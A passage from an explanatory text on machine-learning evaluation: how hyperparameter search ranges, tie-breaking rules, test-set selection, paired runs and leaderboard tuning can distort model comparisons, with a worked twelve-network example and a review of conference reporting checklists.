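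Adam's update formula shows why ε can matter so much. Each step is α·m/(√v + ε), where α is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square. If ε is much larger than √v, the step is almost exactly (α/ε)·m, which is SGD with momentum at a learning rate of α/ε. A search space with large enough values of ε and α therefore includes SGD with momentum, so a thorough search of it should never leave Adam performing much worse than SGD with momentum.

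Bell and colleagues studied the same dispute and found that ε had no significant effect, but they varied it between 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁴, while Cooper and colleagues used values between 10¹⁰ and 10¹² in their final search. The ranges don't overlap, which probably explains the disagreement. Both results can be right, but the one from the lower range is more useful to someone who would never set ε as high as 10¹⁰.

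Significance tests don't protect against this problem. They treat the search ranges as given, so they can't reveal that other ranges would have reversed the result. Cooper and colleagues instead imagine a demon who picks the ranges and seeds, runs as many searches as fit into a time t, and shows the researcher only some of the results. A way of drawing conclusions is safe from deception if, for every claim p,

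¬(◇ₜBp ∧ ◇ₜB¬p).

Here B means "the researcher concludes that", and ◇ₜ means "the demon can bring it about within an expected time t". In words, if the demon can get the researcher to conclude p, it must not also be able to get the researcher to conclude the opposite.

They prove that a cautious form of random search meets this condition. It splits K × R configurations into R groups of K and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. The proof requires R to be at least √(t·e^(γK)/K), where γ limits how much the permitted sampling distributions can differ. This minimum grows exponentially with γK, so the guarantee is practical only if the permitted distributions are very similar.

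They relaxed the rule for their experiment. They ran 200 random configurations per optimiser, repeatedly drew 11 results, and noted which conclusion the majority supported. In 78.8% of 10,000 draws, the majority supported the conclusion that SGD did not outperform Adam. The figure was 83.2% for the same conclusion about SGD with momentum. A researcher who requires 75% agreement would accept both conclusions, one who requires 80% would accept only the second, and one who requires 90% would accept neither.

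A small lab can do something similar by splitting each method's 48 configurations into four groups of 12 and checking whether the same method wins in every group. If the methods are equally good and the groups are independent, one method will win all four 12.5% of the time. Shared validation and test examples make such agreement even more likely, so the check can show that a result is fragile, but agreement across the groups doesn't confirm that it is solid.

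Cooper and colleagues also advise researchers to explain how they chose their ranges and to make them wide enough to include values at which performance starts to get worse. Following this advice is easy and would have exposed the problem with ε.

### The probability of outperforming

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend comparing two methods by the probability that A scores higher than B in a single run of the whole procedure, written P(A > B). For two tuned networks, one can estimate it as follows:

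1. Fix the ranges, the number of configurations, the metric and the selection rule for both methods.
2. Draw a new split into training, validation and test examples, and use it for both methods.
3. Draw new configurations and seeds, run a full search for each method, and select one network from each on the validation set.
4. Score the two selected networks on the test set and record a win, a tie or a loss for A.
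5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 30 times.

The estimate is then

P(A > B) = (wins + ½ × ties) / runs.

Bouthillier and colleagues' formula counts only wins, but Fregonara and colleagues count each tie as half a win. Counting ties this way is better for small test sets, where ties are common. If two equally good methods tie in 30% of runs, each wins only 35%, so counting only wins would make each method seem worse than the other.

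With 48 configurations for each of the two methods, 30 runs require 2,880 trainings, or eight hours at ten seconds each. Nested cross-validation in every run would make better use of 100 examples but require about 25 times as many trainings.

### What pairing does

Using the same splits for both methods removes the shared difficulty of each split, as it does when comparing configurations. The variance of the difference between the methods' scores is

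σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B,

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores across runs and ρ is the correlation between scores from the same run. Suppose both standard deviations are two points and the correlation is 0.6. Pairing reduces the standard deviation of the difference from 2.8 points to 1.8, and ten paired runs then measure the average difference as precisely as 25 unpaired ones.

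Pairing also changes the probability that A wins. If A is one point better on average and the differences are roughly normal, A wins 64% of unpaired comparisons but 71% of paired ones. A report should therefore state whether the runs used the same splits.

Bouthillier and colleagues suggest sharing the other seeds as well. Sharing the seed for initial weights helps little when the networks have different shapes, but it does no harm. Using new seeds in every run matters more, because if all 30 runs start from the same seed, the result may hold only for that seed.

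### Why about 30 runs

The recommended number of runs comes from a formula by the statistician Gottfried Noether:

N ≥ (z_α + z_β)² / (6(γ − ½)²).

Here γ is the probability of outperforming that we want to detect, and it is unrelated to the γ in the previous formula. The values z_α and z_β depend on the accepted rates of false positives and false negatives, and both are 1.645 when those rates are 5%.

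| Probability of outperforming (γ) | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 29 |
| 0.70 | 46 |
| 0.60 | 181 |
| 0.55 | 722 |

Bouthillier and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.75 because it separated noise from typical published improvements on their five tasks. If the differences between the two methods' scores are normally distributed, 0.75 corresponds to an average lead of about two-thirds of the standard deviation of those differences. For smaller leads, the number of training runs needed to detect them quickly becomes impractical.

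Noether's formula is for the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every run of A with every run of B, whereas counting wins within pairs uses fewer comparisons. With 29 pairs, the chance of detecting a win probability of 0.75 at the 5% level is only 83% by an exact binomial calculation. Raising that chance to 95% takes a little over 40 pairs, so 30 is a minimum.

To decide whether A is better, Bouthillier and colleagues compute a confidence interval by resampling the pairs. They require its lower limit to be above 0.5, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, and its upper limit to be above 0.75, so that a meaningful advantage remains possible. Suppose A wins 19 of 30 runs, ties four and loses seven. The estimate is (19 + 4/2)/30 = 0.70, with a 95% interval of about 0.55 to 0.85, so A passes. Passing doesn't show that the probability is at least 0.75, since the estimate here is lower.

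In simulations based on their five tasks, they compared this rule with two common alternatives. Comparing one run of each method gave about 10% false positives and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. Averaging 50 runs and requiring a lead as large as a typical published improvement gave fewer than 5% false positives but missed about 90% of meaningful improvements. Their rule, which uses the probability of outperforming, gave about 5% false positives and missed about 30%. Averaging did badly mainly because the threshold was fixed. A paired t-test, which adapts to the noise, would also be a reasonable choice.

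All these tests use 30 splits of the same 100 examples, so more runs can't show whether a new sample would give a different result.

### Tuning once instead of 30 times

When a full search is too expensive to repeat, many researchers tune each method once and then retrain the chosen configuration with several seeds. The resulting scores all depend on the same search, so they are correlated. With k runs, a variance of V for each score and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the average is

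V/k + ((k − 1)/k)·ρV.

The second part hardly shrinks as k grows. With a correlation of 0.1, an unlimited number of runs is no better than ten independent searches.

Bouthillier and colleagues found that when they tuned once and varied only the initial weights, 100 runs were at most about as informative as two runs with a full hyperparameter search in each. When they also varied the data split and every other source of randomness in training, the 100 runs were as informative as between two and 100 full-search runs, depending on the task. Tuning once instead of in every run reduced the total time from 1,070 hours to 21.

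Varying the split helps so much because the choice of data caused more variance than anything else in the study. Initial weights generally caused less than half as much, and the hyperparameter search caused about as much as initial weights did. Repeating the whole search is usually feasible for a small network on a small dataset, and it matters more there because the selected configuration changes so often.

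### Stable averages and unstable single runs

Fregonara and colleagues used this paired design to measure how much harm tuning on the test set does. The MNIST-1D experiment described earlier was one of five. The others used eight image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and eight pretrained language models on each of RTE, MRPC and CoLA. For each of the 40 combinations of architecture and dataset, they did 30 runs with 30 random configurations each, training 36,000 models in total.

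In every run, they drew a training set by sampling with replacement from the available examples until it was as large as the original pool. This leaves out about 37% of the examples, which they divided equally between validation and test. The test sets ranged from about 509 examples on RTE to 11,040 on CIFAR-10. With a pool of 100 examples, the same scheme would leave about 18 for testing. From each group of 30 models, they selected one on the validation set and one on the test set, and compared the two models' test scores.

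| Dataset | Pairs in a different order in two runs (of 28) | Gain from choosing on the test set | Standard deviation between runs | Models that overtook a rival when only they used the test set (of 8) | Models that overtook a rival when all used the test set (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 5.1 | 0.7 to 1.6 points | 1.8 to 2.5 points | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
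| RTE | 5.2 | 1.3 to 2.8 | 1.8 to 2.7 | 5 | 0 |
| MRPC | 7.2 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 1.2 to 1.4 | 5 | 1 |
| CoLA | 4.0 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 4 | 1 |

The first column of results compares two ordinary runs, with every model selected on validation data. On MRPC, about a quarter of the 28 pairs formed by the eight models changed order between runs. Averages over 30 runs were much steadier. When Fregonara and colleagues resampled the runs and averaged again, fewer than one model in eight moved above another on any dataset. A ranking based on one run per model is therefore weak evidence, even if ranking the same models by their averages over 30 runs would be reliable.

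Choosing on the test set raised the scores in all 40 combinations. In 35 of them, the average gain was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Even gains this small matter, because averaging over more runs reduces noise but not bias. On MNIST-1D, the typical standard deviation of 2.2 points gives a standard error of 0.4 points after 30 runs, while the typical gain stays at 1.1 points.

This is why so many ranks changed when one model was selected on test data and its rivals on validation data. On MNIST-1D, the third-best network averaged 63.6% when selected on validation data and 64.8% when selected on test data. The higher average would put it ahead of the best network, which averaged 64.6% when selected on validation data. Across all five datasets, 18 of the 40 models overtook at least one rival when each was the only model selected on test data.

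When every model used the test set, all the scores rose by similar amounts, and only two models overtook a neighbour. The gaps between those neighbours were 0.30 points on MRPC and 0.14 on CoLA, well within the noise. The best model stayed the same on every dataset. Favouring one method therefore distorted the ranking more than overestimating all of them equally.

Selecting every model on the test set can still distort a comparison. Within single runs, it changed the order of 2.1 pairs on MNIST-1D and 3.6 on MRPC. It also raises some models' scores more than others. On RTE, the weakest model gained 2.8 points and the strongest 1.3, which would matter if their scores had been closer. The higher scores are also misleading. On 2,000 new images, the CIFAR-10 models selected on the test set did no better than those selected on validation data.

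Fregonara and colleagues point out several limits of their study. They used only random search, and a method that learns from earlier test scores, such as Bayesian optimisation or tuning by hand, could overfit more. They tested only classification of images, signals or text, and they cite earlier work suggesting that overfitting may be worse for regression. With thirty runs, the confidence intervals were still wide. The CIFAR-10 models also differed so much in quality that their ranking was hard to change.

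Even their smallest pool had 2,767 examples. A test score from 20 examples has about five times the standard error of one from 509, so chance can inflate the best score found in a search by much more.

### Leaderboards with unequal treatment

Public leaderboards make it easy to tune methods unequally, because anyone can download the test data and nobody can see how the other entries were tuned. The Therapeutics Data Commons runs 22 such leaderboards for predicting whether drugs are toxic and how the body absorbs and processes them. Many of the datasets are small. Of the 18 listed in *A Systematic Evaluation of Co-folding Model Representations for Small-Molecule Learning* (2026), six have fewer than 1,000 molecules, and the leaderboards use only a fifth of each dataset for testing.

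Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026), in *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, tuned two versions of their own models, which combine many decision trees. They chose the input features and hyperparameters for one version by cross-validation on the training data, and for the other by deliberately using the test data. The first version reached the top three on two of the 22 leaderboards, and the second on ten.

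On a 667-molecule leaderboard for predicting which drugs a liver enzyme breaks down, the version tuned on the test data ranked first and the other ranked tenth. Koleiev and colleagues also report larger jumps, such as from 14th to first, but these seem to start from untuned models, so they include the benefit of ordinary tuning. Tuning on the test data didn't always improve the rank. On a 640-molecule leaderboard, both versions ranked 21st.

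Two existing entries had gained an advantage from a programming error. Before tuning, their code split the full dataset again at random, which put some test molecules into the validation set. After Koleiev and colleagues corrected the split, one entry fell from first to third place and the other from second to eighth.

These results agree with those of Fregonara and colleagues, since in both studies a model with access to the test set overtook models without it. The jumps on the leaderboards were larger, probably because the test sets were smaller, many entries had similar scores, and the tuning also covered the choice of input features. The finding that rankings hold when everyone tunes on the test set doesn't much help people reading a leaderboard, because they can't tell which entries were tuned that way.

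A fairer comparison requires rerunning all the methods under the same conditions. *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET* (2026) does this for eleven methods on the same 22 datasets. For each method and dataset, it uses ten partitions of the molecules, each with five folds and five seeds, which gives 250 values. It averages these into a single score and ranks the methods within each dataset, so that each dataset counts once in the overall comparison. For conclusions about one dataset, it compares the methods on ten paired scores, one from each partition.

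The number of datasets matters more than the number of runs for a claim that a method is better in general. Bouthillier and colleagues note that machine-learning papers often include only three to five datasets, too few for the usual tests across datasets. With five, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test can't reach the 5% level even if one method wins on all of them, because its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 6.25%. As an alternative, they mention testing each dataset separately, correcting for the number of tests, and accepting a method only if it does better on every dataset.

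## A worked report on twelve networks

This invented example is small enough to check by hand. Researchers have 80 training, 20 validation and 200 test examples. Each example has 10 input numbers and belongs to one of two classes, and 60% of each set belongs to the larger class. They train ReLU networks with one, two or three hidden layers of 4, 16, 64 or 256 units, once each, and keep the learning rate and all other settings fixed. Each cell gives the number of validation examples right, out of 20, followed by the test accuracy:

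| Hidden layers | Width 4 | Width 16 | Width 64 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 60% | 15, 71% | 16, 74% | 17, 78% |
| 2 | 12, 60% | 17, 66% | 15, 73% | 16, 75% |
| 3 | 12, 60% | 14, 68% | 17, 69% | 12, 60% |

The four networks that got 12 right always predict the larger class. Their predicted probabilities hardly vary across the training inputs, so they count as degenerate.

### One tie and five different results

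Three networks share the best validation accuracy, 17 out of 20, and their test accuracies are 78%, 66% and 69%. The tie rule therefore decides the headline result:

| Rule | Selected network | Weights and biases | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in the list, ordered by depth, then width | 1 layer of 256 | 3,073 | 78% |
| First in the list, ordered by width, then depth | 2 layers of 16 | 465 | 66% |
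| Last in the list, ordered by depth, then width | 3 layers of 64 | 9,089 | 69% |
| Fewest weights and biases | 2 layers of 16 | 465 | 66% |
| Random draw | any of the three | 465 to 9,089 | 71% on average |
| One standard error, then fewest weights and biases | 2 layers of 16 | 465 | 66% |
| One standard error, then fewest layers, then fewest units | 1 layer of 64 | 769 | 74% |

Grid search in scikit-learn sorts hyperparameters by name, so it would return the network with 78% if the researchers named them `depth` and `width`, but the one with 66% if they named them `n_layers` and `hidden_units`.

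The standard error of 17 out of 20 is √(0.85 × 0.15/20), or 8 points, so the threshold under the one-standard-error rule is 77%. The two networks with 16 right also qualify. The rule picks the simplest qualifying network, so the choice depends on what "simplest" means. The network with the fewest weights has two layers, but someone who counts layers first would choose a different network and report 74%.

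Any of these rules is defensible if the researchers chose it before seeing the test scores.

### Results for the whole pool

Test accuracy ranges from 60% to 78% across the twelve networks, with a median of 68.5%. Without the four degenerate networks, the median is 72%.

Validation accuracy separated the failed networks from the others but ranked the others poorly. Its rank correlation with test accuracy is 0.74 across all twelve networks, but only 0.12 across the eight that didn't fail. Picking one of those eight at random gives an average test accuracy of 71.8%, compared with 71.0% for picking the one with the highest validation accuracy and breaking the tie at random.

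The tuning curve shows the same thing. There are 66 ways to choose two of the twelve configurations. In 30 of them the better validation score is 17, in 15 it is 16, in 11 it is 15, in four it is 14, and in six both networks are degenerate. The networks with these scores have average test accuracies of 71%, 74.5%, 72%, 68% and 60%, so the expected test accuracy after two tries is

(30 × 71 + 15 × 74.5 + 11 × 72 + 4 × 68 + 6 × 60)/66 = 70.8%.

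The same calculation for other numbers of tries, without replacement and with ties drawn at random, gives:

| Configurations tried | Expected best validation accuracy | Expected test accuracy of the selected network | Chance that it is degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.9% | 67.8% | 33% |
| 2 | 79.0% | 70.8% | 9% |
| 3 | 81.9% | 71.6% | 2% |
| 4 | 83.3% | 71.7% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 84.5% | 71.3% | 0% |
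| 12 | 85.0% | 71.0% | 0% |

Nearly all the improvement in test accuracy comes from avoiding the degenerate networks, and three tries are usually enough to do that. With more tries, the validation score keeps rising but test accuracy falls by 0.7 points, because the networks that got 17 validation examples right did worse on the test set than those that got 16 right. That decline is far too small to rely on.

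### Test noise and missing seeds

With 200 test examples, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points. The 95% Wilson interval for the network with 78% accuracy runs from 72% to 83%, so that network clearly beats the constant prediction. The interval for the network with 66% accuracy runs from 59% to 72%, so that network may be no better than the constant prediction.

The 12-point difference between these two networks is probably real. Its standard error would be only 4.4 points even if the networks made independent errors. It is not very surprising that they tied on the validation set, because a network with a true accuracy of 66% gets at least 17 of 20 right about 5% of the time, and the researchers had eight working networks.

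Even a real difference between two trained networks doesn't show that one layer of 256 units is better than two layers of 16. Each configuration ran with only one seed, and another seed might have reversed the order. The learning rate was also fixed, and it may suit some sizes better than others. These are both reasons not to report as a finding that wide, shallow networks do best, even though the table seems to show it.

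It may also explain the failures at width 4. The earlier formula for untrained networks implies that dead layers at the start of training would make networks of this width collapse at most 6% of the time with one layer, 12% with two and 18% with three. All three would collapse this way only about 0.1% of the time, so a shared cause, such as an unsuitable learning rate or too few updates, is more likely. Repeating these runs with new seeds and a few learning rates would take minutes.

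It helps to record seeds in a way that lets others repeat any part of the study. Fregonara and colleagues derived all their random numbers from one master seed, with a separate sub-seed for each architecture, run and source of randomness.

The researchers could also have divided their data better. For a network with 75% accuracy, splitting the 220 held-out examples evenly between validation and test would have cut the standard error of the validation score from 9.7 points to 4.1 and raised that of the test score only from 3.1 to 4.1. They would have had to choose this split before looking at any test scores.

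### A misleading report and a fair one

The shortest report of this experiment is:

> Our neural network reached 78% accuracy.

This is true of one trained network, but a reader will probably take it as the accuracy to expect from the method. The sentence also doesn't rule out that the network was selected using the test set, since 78% is the highest of the twelve test scores. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes an automated search tool, ORCETRA, that scored every candidate on the test set and reported the maximum. Its code included a module for making a validation split, but the search never used it. On these twelve networks, such a tool would also report 78%.

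A fair report needs about 150 words and a small table:

We trained twelve networks on 80 examples, one for each combination of depth (1, 2 or 3) and width (4, 16, 64 or 256). Three shared the best validation accuracy, 17 of 20. We had not fixed a tie rule, so we report all three. Their test accuracies on 200 examples were 66%, 69% and 78% (average 71%), each with a standard error of about 3 points. Four networks gave nearly constant output and scored 60%, the share of the larger class. The median test accuracy was 68.5% for all twelve networks and 72% without these four. At least one network clearly beat the constant prediction. We cannot say which depth or width is best, because we used only one learning rate, one seed and one data split.

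| Networks | Number | Lowest test accuracy | Median | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 60% | 68.5% | 67.8% | 78% |
| Not degenerate | 8 | 66% | 72% | 71.8% | 78% |
| Tied for best validation accuracy | 3 | 66% | 69% | 71.0% | 78% |

The full grid of twelve results is short enough to print as well.

### What conferences and journals require

Several large conferences make authors complete a reporting checklist. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejects papers without one. For 2026, it asks authors for the data splits, the hyperparameters and how they chose them, and for error bars with a statement of what varied between runs. It also asks whether the project used more computing than the paper reports, for example on failed experiments. Authors may answer "no" if they give a good reason.

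AAAI (2025), which runs another large AI conference, asked authors submitting to its 2026 meeting to state the number and range of values tried for each hyperparameter, the criterion for choosing the final values, and the number of runs behind each result. For 2027, AAAI requires authors to submit a completed checklist with the paper and tells reviewers to ignore promises to release code later.

The researchers in the example could answer the question about values by listing three depths and four widths, without saying whether they trained all twelve combinations. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) examines an earlier checklist for language-processing research that included a specific question about the number of search trials.

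ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for language-processing conferences, asks for more of the information that a report on the twelve networks needs. It asks authors to report the results of their hyperparameter searches, including runs that they stopped early or that didn't lead to the best result. They should also say whether a score is a maximum, an average or a single run, and give the same model's validation score with each test score.

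Other guidelines are less strict about reporting the search. Under the *Reproducibility* guidelines for IJCAI, another international AI conference, reviewers can rate experimental results as "credible" if the paper lists the final hyperparameters. Only the higher rating, "convincing", calls for the ranges and the selection criterion. Authors don't have to submit the form.

*REFORMS checklist template*, by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, has 32 questions for scientists who use machine learning in other fields. Authors should justify their hyperparameter ranges as well as state them, explain why comparisons with other methods are fair, and give the number of examples in each class. Nature's *Machine Learning Checklist* includes a comparison with trivial models, such as always predicting the most frequent class. In the example, this baseline would alert readers to the networks that scored 60%.

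None of these six current checklists asks how authors broke ties or how many of their networks had constant output. A paper can therefore answer most of the questions properly and still mislead:

> We searched depths of 1 to 3 and widths of 4 to 256, with one run per configuration, and selected the network with the highest validation accuracy (85%). Its test accuracy was 78%, with a 95% interval of 72% to 83% from sampling of test examples.

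This gives the ranges, the selection criterion, the number of runs, the validation score and a correct interval with its source, but readers still can't tell that two other networks had the same validation accuracy and did much worse on the test set. Of the requirements above, ACL Rolling Review's request for the results of the whole search is the most likely to reveal this.

The teaching text *Natural Language Processing* (2026) asks students for much the same information. They must report the number of candidates and the distribution of validation scores, and record failed trials as well as the winning candidate.

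Benchmarks can also prescribe how to run the search. *GEO-Bench-2* (2025), a benchmark for AI models that work with geographical data, allows at most 16 trials per dataset and requires entrants to select the best configuration on the validation set. Entrants then train that configuration five more times and score each run on the test set. In the twelve-network example, five more runs of the selected configuration would show how much its accuracy depends on the seed, but not what would have happened if the other tied configuration had been selected.

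### A checklist for readers

The following table lists what to look for in someone else's paper, and which of these organisations or researchers ask authors for it:

| What to look for | Sign that something is wrong | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples in each split | Percentages without counts | ACL Rolling Review, Kapoor and colleagues |
| Number of configurations and their ranges | Only the winning settings, or a winner at the edge of a range | AAAI and Kapoor and colleagues, mainly for the ranges |
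| Data used for selection | No mention of a validation set | ACL Rolling Review, Nature |
| Tie rule and number of tied networks | Selection by accuracy on a few dozen examples, with no mention of ties | Nobody |
| Score of a constant prediction, and number of degenerate networks | Several identical scores near the share of the larger class | Nature, for the baseline only |
| Scores of all configurations | Only the best score, or exclusions without a rule | ACL Rolling Review |
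| Validation score of the reported network | Missing, or presented as the final result | ACL Rolling Review |
| Seeds and splits | A "±" that doesn't say what varied | NeurIPS |
| Tuning of competing methods | A tuned new method against older ones with default settings | Kapoor and colleagues |
| Related examples and preprocessing | More scans than patients and a random split, or scaling before the split | Kapoor and colleagues |
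| Scope of the claim | A general claim about depth or width from one selected network | NeurIPS |

These signs are reasons to look more closely, but some have innocent explanations. For instance, a winning setting may fall at the edge of its range by chance. Fregonara and colleagues made this easier to judge by publishing where the winning settings fell within their ranges across all their runs.

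Readers can use simple arithmetic to find some problems. Accuracy on 20 examples is always a multiple of 5%, so a validation accuracy of 83% must be an average over several runs or splits, or the validation set had a different size. If a paper reports a two-point improvement on 50 test examples, the new method got one more example right.

The completed checklist is also worth reading, because a "no" beside the question about error bars may be more informative than the results section. NeurIPS publishes the checklist with the paper, and AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, has authors put it after the references.

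Reporting the scores of every run is even better. The checklist that Schneider and colleagues completed for their study of overtuning has an item on whether the raw results are included. With the raw results for the twelve networks, a reader could quickly find the three-way tie and see what each tie rule would have selected.
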